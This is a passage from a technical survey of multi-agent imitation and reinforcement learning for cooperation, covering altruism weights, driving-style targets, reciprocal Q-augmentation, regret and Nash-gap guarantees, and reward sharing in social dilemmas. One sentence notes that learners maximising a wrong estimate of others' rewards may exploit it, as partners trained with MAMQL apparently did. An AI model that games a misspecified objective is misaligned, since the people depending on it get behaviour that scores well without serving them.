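$$r_1 + \lambda_{\text{AI}}(r_2 - 0.25\, r_1) = (1 - 0.25\,\lambda_{\text{AI}})\, r_1 + \lambda_{\text{AI}}\, r_2.$$

Once $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ passes 4, the AI is willing to ruin its own work even when that doesn't help the other chef. So raising the weight is safe only if the designer has a good estimate of what the others want.

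### Choosing a driving style from mixed recordings

Koev also puts a social term in the learner, but writes it by hand instead of inferring it. Driving data often mix pushy and considerate drivers, and a learner that tries to explain all of them with one reward may settle on an arbitrary compromise. The thesis addresses this problem.

The starting point is IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a function $Q$ and derives the reward implied by it, $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation. Koev adds a penalty that pulls this implied reward towards a target:

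$$L_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(s,a) - \kappa\,(\cos\theta\; r_{\text{own}} + \sin\theta\; r_{\text{social}})\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the target's scale and its influence on the result, and $\theta$ is the angle the designer wants. The social part rewards a car for slowing down near an intersection while others approach, and penalises it for forcing them to brake. The learner still imitates every recording, so it can learn driving skills from all of them, while the penalty steers it towards one style.

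Koev tested this in a simulated intersection, using equal numbers of recordings from programs trained at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, and averaged each result over five random starts.

| Target | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time | Share of time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (egoistic) | 29% | 55% | 16% | 21% |
| 45° (prosocial) | 23% | 46% | 32% | 33% |
| 90° (altruistic) | 11% | 1% | 88% | 71% |
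| no social term | 18% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

The angle clearly changes how the car drives, but it is less certain that it makes the car better at sharing the road. The prosocial car collided less often than the egoistic car, but it also got across less often. The egoistic car had 0.53 collisions per successful crossing and the prosocial car had 0.50, so most of the apparent gain in safety may come from attempting fewer crossings. Koev also notes that the prosocial learner collided less than the prosocial expert (23% against 25%), but that difference is within the variation between runs.

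The altruistic car almost never crossed, because the social term rewards yielding rather than the other drivers' success. At the narrow door, an agent that cared only about its partner would still go through when the partner waited, because the partner then gets 8 instead of 5. The car is rewarded for slowing down, so it has no similar reason to get out of the way.

The experiment also doesn't show that a social term can turn purely selfish recordings into considerate driving, because two thirds of the recordings came from prosocial or altruistic experts. Koev's penalty applies only to recorded situations and actions. If nobody in the data ever yielded, the penalty could make pushing ahead look worse but couldn't directly teach the car that yielding is good.

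### Selecting the experts who help

A learner can also imitate considerate behaviour without a social term in its objective, if someone chooses the right experts for it to imitate. In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer and colleagues use each group's joint score to work out each agent's contribution. They define an agent's exchange value as the expected change in the group's score when that agent replaces a randomly chosen one. The learner then imitates only agents with a high exchange value.

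Suppose recordings of the prisoner's dilemma include one player who always cooperates and several who always defect. Two defectors have a total welfare of 2. Replacing one of them with the cooperator raises it to 5, so the cooperator has a high exchange value even though it earns nothing. Two clones of the cooperator would earn a total of 6. Selecting the players with the highest individual rewards would pick the defectors.

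Like the inference of altruism weights, this works best when the same agents appear in several groups, since we can then tell who is responsible for a good result. But it can only select behaviour that someone has already demonstrated. If every expert defects, swapping them around always leaves the total at 2, so the totals can't distinguish one expert from another. Data augmentation would have to add a cooperator before there was one to select.

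### Replacing the partner's reward with one's own

In two papers from October 2026, agents learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. Both methods train agents by trial and error rather than from demonstrations, and both still give weight to the partner's interests.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, train an agent to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions. (The "augmentation" in the title refers to the value function $Q$, not to training data.) If the agent takes action $a$ and its partner takes action $b$, the agent values the result at

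$$Q_{\text{coop}}(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + \alpha\, Q(s, \hat b, a),$$

where $\hat b$ is the predicted response. The second term swaps the two players' positions. It estimates how good the result would be for the agent if it were in the partner's place.

The number $\alpha$ works as an altruism weight. In the running prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agent expects its partner to defect whatever it does. Cooperating is then worth $0 + 5\alpha$ and defecting is worth $1 + \alpha$, so the agent cooperates once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.25. If it expects its partner to cooperate, the threshold is two thirds. The thresholds for $\lambda$ are the same because the players in this game have the same rewards.

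An agent that used only this cooperative policy was easy to exploit. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 4, it earned 0.7 per round against a standard self-interested learner, which earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore train a second, adversarial policy by changing the formula's plus sign to a minus, which amounts to spite. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's actions leave it than cooperation would have. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the adversarial policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperating.

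This combination taught the self-interested learner to cooperate. Two copies of that learner had settled on a total of 2 per round, but the learner and the switching agent together reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both were learning at once. The switching agent has a built-in concern for its partner, while the learner cooperates only because defecting gets punished.

Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, the game of harvesting apples and cleaning a river, where coordination matters more. The total reward was 18 with the always-cooperative agent, 16 with the switching agent and 14 with two self-interested learners. The results varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain.

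Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use a similar substitute for the partner's reward. Each agent learns a model $f_i$ that predicts its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the model to another agent's experience:

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j').$$

The result is an estimate of what agent $i$ would have earned in agent $j$'s place. The agent adds up these estimates over time and feeds them into a standard social preference, either by changing its reward or by changing how strongly each action affects its policy.

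The method lets an agent cooperate by estimating others' outcomes instead of observing their rewards, but it still relies on altruism. In the simplest version, the agent gains the others' estimated average outcome multiplied by a fixed weight, which is again the altruism weight. Another version uses the social value orientation angle.

A third version, inequity aversion, works differently. The agent dislikes earning less than others, with weight $\alpha$, and also dislikes earning more, with weight $\beta$. For two agents with totals $x_i$ and $x_j$, the social term is

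$$F_i = -\alpha \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

In the running prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator then scores $5 - 5\beta$, so an agent with $\beta$ above 0.4 prefers to cooperate, which scores 3. Against a defector, cooperating scores $-5\alpha$ and defecting scores 1, so the agent always defects. An agent with an altruism weight of 0.5 does the reverse in both cases. Two agents with $\beta$ above 0.4 can still get stuck in mutual defection, because neither wants to cooperate first.

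Mohamed and colleagues tested their method on three games in which someone has to make a sacrifice for the group or hold back from overusing a shared resource. In each game, the best version of the method earned more in total than agents without social preferences. In two games, it matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In one of those, Clean Up, the inequity-averse version produced more in total, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In the third game, Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, although nearly all the extra went to one agent.

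Both substitutes depend on the partner wanting roughly what the agent wants. Morri and colleagues found that players still cooperated when their payoffs differed in size but had the same order of preference. In Mohamed and colleagues' main experiments, every agent earned rewards for the same events. The kitchen would be harder, because a chef who cares about deliveries and judges a colleague's situation by its own preferences would help with deliveries even if the colleague only wanted to cook.

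For solo recordings, the assumption can be reasonable. If an expert recorded alone wants to get through the door, another expert coming the other way probably wants the same. A designer could infer one expert's reward and use it to judge samples from both experts without recording them together.

### Does choosing the samples count as altruism?

The 2020 paper by Fukumoto, Tadokoro and Takadama is said to model altruism, which augmentation is supposed to avoid. The obvious objection is that someone had to decide which generated samples were good, and that this decision already reflected a concern for others.

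Ueki and Takadama's later maze method shows where such a decision can enter. As the learner practises, the method gives each trajectory an individual score, for instance for reaching the goal quickly, and a cooperation score, for instance for avoiding collisions:

$$E_{\text{opt}} = E_{\text{indi}} + E_{\text{coop}}.$$

The method archives trajectories whose total passes a threshold. Once every agent has at least one, the archived trajectories replace the original expert recordings as the examples to imitate. The learner is trained only to resemble the examples. In tests with 30 random starts, the experts averaged 3.0 collisions, the same learner without the archive averaged 1.3, and the learner with it averaged 0.7.

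The cooperation score is part of the filter, as the objection says, but in this maze it doesn't amount to altruism. Each agent loses 100 for a collision, so a selfish agent that knew about the other would also prefer the trajectories without collisions. The filter supplies information that the solo experts lacked, and the learner does what those experts would have wanted to do with it.

In a one-step prisoner's dilemma, the objection is much stronger. Defecting earns the agent more whatever the partner does, so a filter that uses only the agent's own reward for each action cannot rank cooperation above defection. Suppose the filter instead scores a sample by $r_i + w\, r_j$. With a cooperating partner, cooperation scores $3 + 3w$ and defection scores 5, so cooperation ranks higher only when $w$ exceeds two thirds, the same weight on the partner's reward that an altruistic learner needs.

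The two approaches can even produce the same policy. Suppose a generator proposes actions with probabilities $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, and a designer gives each sample a training weight of $\exp(\beta(r_i + w\,r_j))$. A clone of the weighted data converges to

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\beta\,(r_i + w\, r_j)\big).$$

If the generator proposes both actions equally often, the clone chooses the same way as a noisy agent with an altruism weight of $w$. With $w = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and a cooperating partner, the clone and the agent each cooperate 88% of the time. Someone who knew the payoffs and watched the clone play could infer an altruism weight of 1, although no such number appears in the clone's objective.

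A defender of augmentation could reply that the filter needn't weigh one agent's reward against another's. It could keep only joint outcomes in which each agent earns more than it did in the recordings. After recordings of mutual defection, where each earned 1, this rule accepts mutual cooperation and rejects the outcomes in which one agent exploits the other. Each agent could agree to the rule for selfish reasons. But the rule rejects the sample in which the first agent earns 5 only because the second agent earns nothing, so it still takes the second agent's interests into account, using them to rule out outcomes rather than weighing them against the first agent's.

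Purely selfish agents can learn to cooperate, but this depends on the game. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents that optimized only their own rewards learned to cooperate because the dilemma was repeated and their partners adapted. Neither the learner nor the choice of partners included a preference for cooperative outcomes.

### What difference does the location make?

Even if a filter and an altruism term can produce the same policy, the designer's choice between them matters when something changes after training.

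An explicit altruism weight is easier to adjust than a data filter. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards once and then produced partners across the whole range of altruism. Koev recorded each car's own reward and its social reward separately, so one dataset worked for every target angle. A designer who has filtered the data must score the samples again to change the standard, and may have to generate new ones if the rejected samples were not kept.

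The explicit version can also adapt better to new situations. Suppose an agent trained at the narrow door comes to one wide enough for two. If it maximises both agents' rewards and can practise or plan at the new door, it can discover that going together earns 20. A clone has learned to wait when someone is coming, but its objective doesn't include the reason for waiting.

On the other hand, a filter limits the damage from a bad estimate of what others want. It can only choose among the generator's samples, so if those all resemble ordinary behaviour, the worst result is an ordinary mistake. A learner that maximises a wrong estimate will search for behaviour that scores well on it, as the supposedly helpful partners trained with MAMQL may have done. A high altruism weight makes this worse.

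Filtering also makes the source of the cooperation harder to trace. Koev argues that an explicit target angle lets a regulator compare a car's intended and actual behaviour. Someone who receives only a filtered dataset can't tell whether the experts cooperated or the designer discarded the uncooperative examples.

The source of an agent's cooperation matters most if the agent keeps learning. Suppose two agents both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, one because it imitates cooperative training data and the other because it has an altruism weight of 1. If the first agent continues to train on its own reward, it will learn to defect, since defecting earns more whatever its partner does. The second will still cooperate if it continues to train on its altruistic objective. A designer who expects an agent to keep learning from its own rewards in a one-step dilemma therefore needs to build concern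 for others into the agent's objective or keep adding cooperative samples throughout training.

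## What can be guaranteed, and where must these methods fail?

With enough data, a policy cloned from experts will earn about as much as the experts do, as long as everyone else behaves as in the demonstrations. If a partner can change its behaviour, any guarantee depends on what the experts would have done in situations they may never have faced. The known guarantees also compare the clone only with the experts, so they don't cover generated samples that replace a selfish action with a cooperative one.

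### Matching rewards and removing reasons to deviate

Tang, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, imagine a mediator that privately recommends an action to each agent, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator learns from recordings of an expert mediator. If every driver obeys, what matters is the value gap, the most that any agent loses compared with following the expert:

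$$\text{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i \big(V_i(\pi_E) - V_i(\pi)\big).$$

Drivers may also ignore the app when another route suits them better. Regret is the most that any one agent could gain by doing so while the others obey, and the regret gap compares the learner's regret with the expert's:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big(V_i(\pi_{\phi_i}) - V_i(\pi)\big), \qquad \text{RegretGap}(\pi) = \text{Regret}(\pi) - \text{Regret}(\pi_E).$$

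Here $\phi_i$ is a rule agent $i$ uses to replace recommended actions with others, and $\pi_{\phi_i}$ is the resulting joint behaviour. When agents have separate policies and no mediator, regret equals exploitability.

In the two running examples, learning to cooperate affects these gaps differently. A negative gap means that the learner does better than the experts.

| Game | Experts | Learners | Value gap | Regret gap |
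|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | both go | both go | 0 | 0 |
| Doorway | both go | one goes, one waits | −6 | −6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both defect | both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both defect | both cooperate | −2 | 2 |

Taking turns at the door raises both agents' rewards and removes their reasons to deviate. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also raises both rewards, but it gives each agent a reason to deviate that the experts didn't have, so a method that aims for a regret gap of zero would rule out cooperation there.

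The value gap is easier to close than the regret gap. Tang and colleagues show that if a clone's average error is $\epsilon$ over a task of $H$ steps, the value gap is at most a multiple of $\epsilon H^2$, as in single-agent imitation. Inverse reinforcement learning, which lets the learner act in the environment during training, lowers this bound to a multiple of $\epsilon H$, but neither result limits the regret gap.

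### What the recordings leave out

Tang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents share every reward. At the start, both experts choose action 1 and enter a branch with no reward. If agent 1 chose action 2 instead, the pair would reach a junction that the experts never visit. There, both experts would choose action 3, and neither agent could avoid the zero-reward branch by changing its own actions alone. The learners copy the experts in every state the experts visit, but both choose action 1 at the junction. Agent 1 can therefore switch to action 2 at the start and again at the junction, which leads to a branch with a reward of 1 per step. The learners' recorded behaviour is identical to the experts' and the value gap is zero, but the regret gap is $H - 2$.

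Because the agents share rewards, this deviation benefits both. A large regret gap can therefore mean that both agents could get more reward, rather than that one can harm the other.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a more worrying example. Two experts play 100 rounds, cooperating at first and then copying each other's last move. They cooperate throughout and earn 300 each, and the most either could gain by changing its policy is 2, by defecting in the last round. Their clones also earn 300 each, so the value gap is zero. But the recordings never show what to do after a defection. If the clones keep cooperating after one, a partner that always defects earns 500, which is 200 more than it would earn by cooperating, and the regret gap is then 198.

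Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts, which show where the problem comes from:

$$V_i(\pi_{\phi}) - V_i(\pi) = \underbrace{V_i(\pi_{\phi}) - V_i(\pi_{E,\phi})}_{\text{learner vs expert, after deviating}} + \underbrace{V_i(\pi_{E,\phi}) - V_i(\pi_E)}_{\text{expert's own regret}} + \underbrace{V_i(\pi_E) - V_i(\pi)}_{\text{value gap}}.$$

A constant defector earns only 104 against the original experts, who retaliate from the second round on. The three parts are therefore 396, −196 and 0, which add up to 200. Imitation on the recorded path controls only the last part, and the first depends on how the clones respond to defection. If they chose at random after a defection, which is what the counting formula gives for unseen situations, the most a partner could gain would fall to 26.5.

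Tang and colleagues give two conditions under which a learner can close the regret gap. One is coverage: the experts visit every situation at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time. The regret gap of a plain clone is then at most a multiple of

$$\frac{\epsilon\, u\, H}{\beta},$$

where $u$ limits how much a single wrong step can cost. If the rarest situation makes up a thousandth of the data, dividing by $\beta$ makes the bound a thousand times larger. Their MALICE algorithm removes this factor by giving more weight to errors in situations that a deviating agent would visit often.

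The other condition is an expert who can answer questions. BLADES, an extension of DAgger, lets agents deviate in every way under consideration and asks the expert what to recommend in the resulting situations. This also gives a bound proportional to $\epsilon u H$, without requiring the recordings to cover those situations. Both algorithms are theoretical, and Freihaut and colleagues note that checking every possible deviation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of situations.

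### How much data does a stable copy need?

Tang and colleagues show how imitation errors turn into regret, but not how many recordings it takes to make those errors small. Freihaut and colleagues calculate this for behavioural cloning. Their main result is for two-player games in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, with experts who play a Nash equilibrium. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

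$$\text{NashGap}(\hat\pi) \le C\, \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|\,\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded games, $|S|$ is the number of situations and $|A|$ is the larger of the two agents' numbers of actions. The deviation coefficient $C$ measures how far a self-interested agent could take the game away from the recordings:

$$C = \max_s \frac{d_1(s)}{d_E(s)} + \max_s \frac{d_2(s)}{d_E(s)}.$$

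Here $d_E(s)$ is how often the experts visit situation $s$, and $d_1(s)$ is how often agent 1 would visit $s$ if it played against the real expert using its best response to agent 2's clone. The second term reverses the roles. If there are several best responses, the bound uses the one with the largest ratio. When $C$ is ten times as large, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many recordings.

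If a best response leads to situations the experts never encounter, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens with the clones that don't retaliate, because the best response to them is to defect and the recordings contain no defections.

Freihaut and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that learns only from fixed recordings can solve this problem in general. For any such algorithm, they construct a game with infinite $C$ in which the expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with unlimited data. Each reward in this game lies between −1 and 1, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the expected gap is at least 100. The result holds even if the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to every action. In Tang and colleagues' example, a learner with that knowledge could steer back to situations the experts had visited. It has no safe way back in this game,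 because each combination of actions at the critical point leads to a different, unrecorded situation.

An accurate simulator therefore isn't enough when the recordings contain no rewards. If the rewards were known too, the learner could look for a stable policy by planning, without relying on the experts' choices.

Freihaut and colleagues also present two algorithms that avoid $C$ by asking the experts questions during training. The first relies on a separate procedure that computes best responses, and the number of questions it needs to bring the Nash gap down to $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The second doesn't need this procedure, but its number of questions grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$. Halving the gap requires 16 times as many questions with the first algorithm and 256 times as many with the second.

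### A perfect match can still be exploitable

Bergerault and colleagues ask what matching the recorded behaviour exactly would guarantee. If the experts visit every situation, and the learner matches how often they take each action in each one, it recovers their policy and is as stable as they are. If either condition fails, the learned policy can be highly exploitable.

In one of their examples, two agents with shared rewards move among three states. The experts always match each other's actions, while the learners always choose different ones. Both pairs visit the three states equally often, but the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step and the learners lose an average of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, one learner could gain at least 167 in total discounted reward by switching to the expert's action. A method that matches only how often the experts visited each state, and not their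 actions, can't distinguish the two pairs.

Even if a learner also matches the demonstrated actions, its behavior in unvisited situations remains unconstrained, as Tang and colleagues' example shows. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, even when the whole game is known, calculating the lowest exploitability consistent with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for finding one, so a designer can't generally derive an exact guarantee of stability from a small training error.

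They do obtain a useful guarantee when each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do. With $n$ agents and a cloning error of $\epsilon$,

$$\text{NashGap}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Defecting in a one-step prisoner's dilemma is such a policy, so the guarantee applies to policies that faithfully copy mutual defection. These are stable but leave both agents badly off.

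For other games, the bound has an extra term for how much an agent's best response changes when its partners' policies change slightly. That term can be zero in the door example. If two experts have settled on an order, the agent that goes first should still go first as long as the other waits more than 6 times in 11, so small cloning errors don't change its best response.

### Guarantees for generated samples

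Bergerault and colleagues suggest that adding suboptimal trajectories to expert demonstrations might improve the guarantees. These trajectories could cover situations that follow a deviation. If 5% of the data came from those situations, in the same proportions as a deviating agent would visit them, the corresponding ratio in $C$ could not exceed 20, however rarely the experts visited them.

But the guarantees also require the expert's action in each situation, which a generator can only estimate. In the repeated dilemma, adding samples in which an agent retaliates after a defection would bring the clones' regret back to the experts' level. If the agent kept cooperating in those samples instead, the regret gap would stay at 198, even though the added data would cover the same situations and could look equally diverse.

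For a selfish expert, the correct action in this sense is the selfish one. A generator that imitated such an expert perfectly could close the regret gap without raising welfare in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding cooperation could raise welfare, but the generator's samples would then count as errors under a theorem about matching the expert. The designer needs information beyond the recordings to know whether those errors are improvements, as the earlier comparison of two games with identical recordings showed.

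### The cost of unconditional cooperation

The simplest way to add cooperation is to make an agent cooperate with some probability $q$, whatever its partner does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma calculation, two copies of this agent earn $1 + 3q - q^2$ each. But against a partner that always defects, the agent earns $1 - q$ and the partner earns $1 + 4q$.

| Chance of cooperating | Clone earns against its copy | Clone earns against a defector | Defector earns |
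|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

A test that pairs the clone only with copies of itself shows steady improvement and misses the growing loss to defectors.

The overall effect depends on whom the clone meets. If a fraction $p$ of its partners are copies and the rest always defect, it earns more than it would in a world of constant defection only when

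$$p > \frac{1}{4-q}.$$

An agent that rarely cooperates needs about a quarter of its partners to be clones of itself, and one that always cooperates needs a third. Even then, a defector facing the same mixture of partners earns $q + pq^2$ more than the clone. Users who keep the agents with the highest individual rewards will therefore gradually replace the cooperative agents with defectors.

In a game played once between strangers, the policy has no way to tell a cooperator from a defector, so cooperating with any nonzero probability leaves it open to exploitation.

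### Cooperation that depends on the partner

In a repeated game, the designer can add samples in which the agent cooperates after its partner cooperates and defects after its partner defects. Recordings of selfish experts who always defect already contain the second kind, but they contain no responses to cooperation. The added cooperative samples therefore have to outweigh recorded defections only on the opening move.

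For example, suppose the data contain 100 games between constant defectors. The designer adds 900 opening moves of cooperation, so the clone opens by cooperating 90% of the time, then copies its partner's last move. Over a long game against a copy of itself, it averages 2.89 points per round, the same as a clone that unconditionally cooperates 90% of the time. But over 100 rounds against a constant defector, the conditional clone scores an average of 0.9 fewer points in total than it would by always defecting, while the unconditional clone scores 90 fewer.

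To do this, the policy must see its partner's last move and know when a new game has begun. If the training data leave out the last move, the clone can't distinguish the two kinds of sample. With equal numbers of each, it cooperates half the time whatever its partner does, even though the designer made the action in every sample depend on the partner's last move.

Copying the partner's last move works badly when agents make mistakes. One accidental defection makes the two agents take turns retaliating, and another mistake can lead to mutual defection. If both agents make rare, random mistakes, their long-run average payoff is 2.25. The designer can help them recover by adding samples of forgiveness, in which the agent cooperates after a defection. If the agent forgives with probability $v$, a partner that defects once gains 2 immediately and loses an average of $3(1-v)$ in the next round.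 Defecting therefore lowers the partner's total payoff if $v$ is below one third, which means fewer than one sample of forgiveness for every two of retaliation. However, against a partner that always defects, forgiveness lowers the agent's average payoff by $v$ per round.

A longer history could help the agent distinguish accidental from persistent defection, but it also creates more situations to cover. With two agents and two actions each, there are 4 possible histories of one round, 1,024 of five rounds and more than a million of ten. As the history grows, recordings or generated samples soon can't cover every possibility, so the designer has to summarise the history, for instance by counting recent defections.

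### Learning from a population's own games

Recordings of existing cooperators might supply these conditional responses, so that the designer doesn't have to invent them. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies how many recordings an outsider needs before it can cooperate with members of the recorded population. Two agents play a one-step game for $T$ rounds, and each has a private type that determines its rewards. The recordings show everyone's actions and types, but the outsider doesn't know its partner's type when it plays.

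Imitating a member for the whole game would take too much data, since its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Loftin and colleagues propose a strategy called imitate-then-commit:

1. Copy a member of the population for the first $\tilde T$ rounds.
2. Use the actions observed so far to choose a strategy that would make the partner about as well off as it has been, provided the partner responds sensibly.
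3. Keep to that strategy for the rest of the game, so that the partner can learn to respond to it.

They measure success by altruistic regret, which is how far the partner's reward falls short of a good equilibrium. The part of their bound that depends on the amount of data is proportional to

$$\frac{N^{2(\tilde T + 1)}\, |\Theta|\, \tilde T^2 \log K}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of recorded games, $N$ is the number of actions and $|\Theta|$ is the number of types. The important saving is that the exponent contains $\tilde T$ rather than $T$. With two actions, $N^{2(\tilde T+1)}$ is 4,096 if the outsider imitates for five rounds, but about $6 \times 10^{60}$ if it imitates for a hundred.

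The bound assumes that members of the population are consistent and compatible. A member is consistent if it does almost as well as it could have with any single action, given what its partner did. Members are compatible if any two of them do about as well together as they would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

If members are consistent but not compatible, they may settle on bad outcomes every time, and the outsider can't learn how to reach a better one even from unlimited recordings. If they are compatible but not consistent, they may begin with a secret handshake and spend the rest of the game punishing anyone who gets it wrong. The outsider then has to imitate the handshake perfectly, and the number of recordings it needs grows exponentially with the handshake's length.

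*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same theory to AI assistants. In its example, an assistant keeps allocating work unfairly, so employees stop mentioning their personal constraints. Records of people working together may not include this reaction, because a human colleague would have adjusted sooner.

Neither kind of selfish expert fits this theory well. Experts recorded alone at the door fail both requirements, since they go even when their partner always goes, and two of them jam. Constant defectors in the prisoner's dilemma satisfy both, but mutual defection counts as the best available equilibrium because it is the only one in a single round. An outsider can therefore have zero altruistic regret while both agents earn 1.

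The theory also excludes agents that sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. Consistency compares an agent's reward with what another action would have earned if the partner's actions had stayed the same. Against a partner who cooperated in every round, defecting appears to earn 5 instead of 3, even though the partner would have retaliated. As Loftin and colleagues note, mutual defection is the only outcome of the dilemma in which neither player has positive regret. Their bounds are therefore more useful for learning how a population coordinates than for getting selfish agents to cooperate in a dilemma.

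### How much reward must agents share?

To judge how hard it will be to sustain cooperation, a designer can measure how strongly the game's rewards work against it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) does this for one-step games by letting agents exchange part of their rewards. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

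$$R_i' = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

The self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. It lies between $1/n$, where everyone effectively receives the same team reward, and 1, where no sharing is necessary.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, if each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to its partner, defecting against a cooperator is worth $5s$ and cooperating is worth 3. Agents therefore prefer to cooperate when they keep less than 60% of their reward. This threshold is equivalent to an altruism weight of two thirds, since an agent that keeps 60% weights its partner's reward two thirds as much as its own ($0.4/0.6$).

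Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate this threshold in games too complicated to solve by hand. They first train each agent on its own reward, adding players gradually, until the agents can play the full game. They then lower $s$ in stages, continuing to train the same agents, and look for the largest $s$ at which total reward is not statistically worse than the best they measured. This is a demanding test because reward sharing has to change selfish policies the agents have already learned.

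The experiments covered three games, with five random starts each. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as fewer are left. Total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the estimated threshold lies between 29% and 33%. At 29%, each agent gives about 12% of its reward to each of the six others. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, the threshold was between 25% and 29%. After training with sharing, one agent in a recorded run cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

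The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Eating a red mushroom gives an agent a reward of 1, while eating a green one gives a reward of 2 divided among all five players. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat them too. Willis and colleagues found that green mushrooms were the better choice even for a purely selfish agent, and that reward sharing didn't help. Selfish learners still mostly ate red ones because the benefit of eating green ones came many steps later.

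A small change in the data is most likely to be enough where agents behave badly because they haven't discovered what is good for them, as in games like this or at the narrow door. A few good examples could show them the better behaviour, and their own rewards would then reinforce it. In Commons Harvest or a one-step prisoner's dilemma, a clone can also learn to cooperate from added samples, but further training on its own reward would push it back towards selfishness. The self-interest level measures the strength of that push, not the number of samples needed.

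It can also make the problem look harder than it is. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* assigns the same level to a single round and to a game repeated a fixed number of times. However, the agents trained by Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate over 100 rounds without sharing any reward.

The starting policy also matters. Willis and colleagues repeated the training in Commons Harvest and Clean Up with agents that had learned the game alone. These agents still failed to cooperate without sharing rewards, but with sharing they cooperated while keeping slightly more of their own reward than the estimated threshold allowed. Solo demonstrations may therefore be a better starting point than recordings of experts who have already learned to exploit one another.
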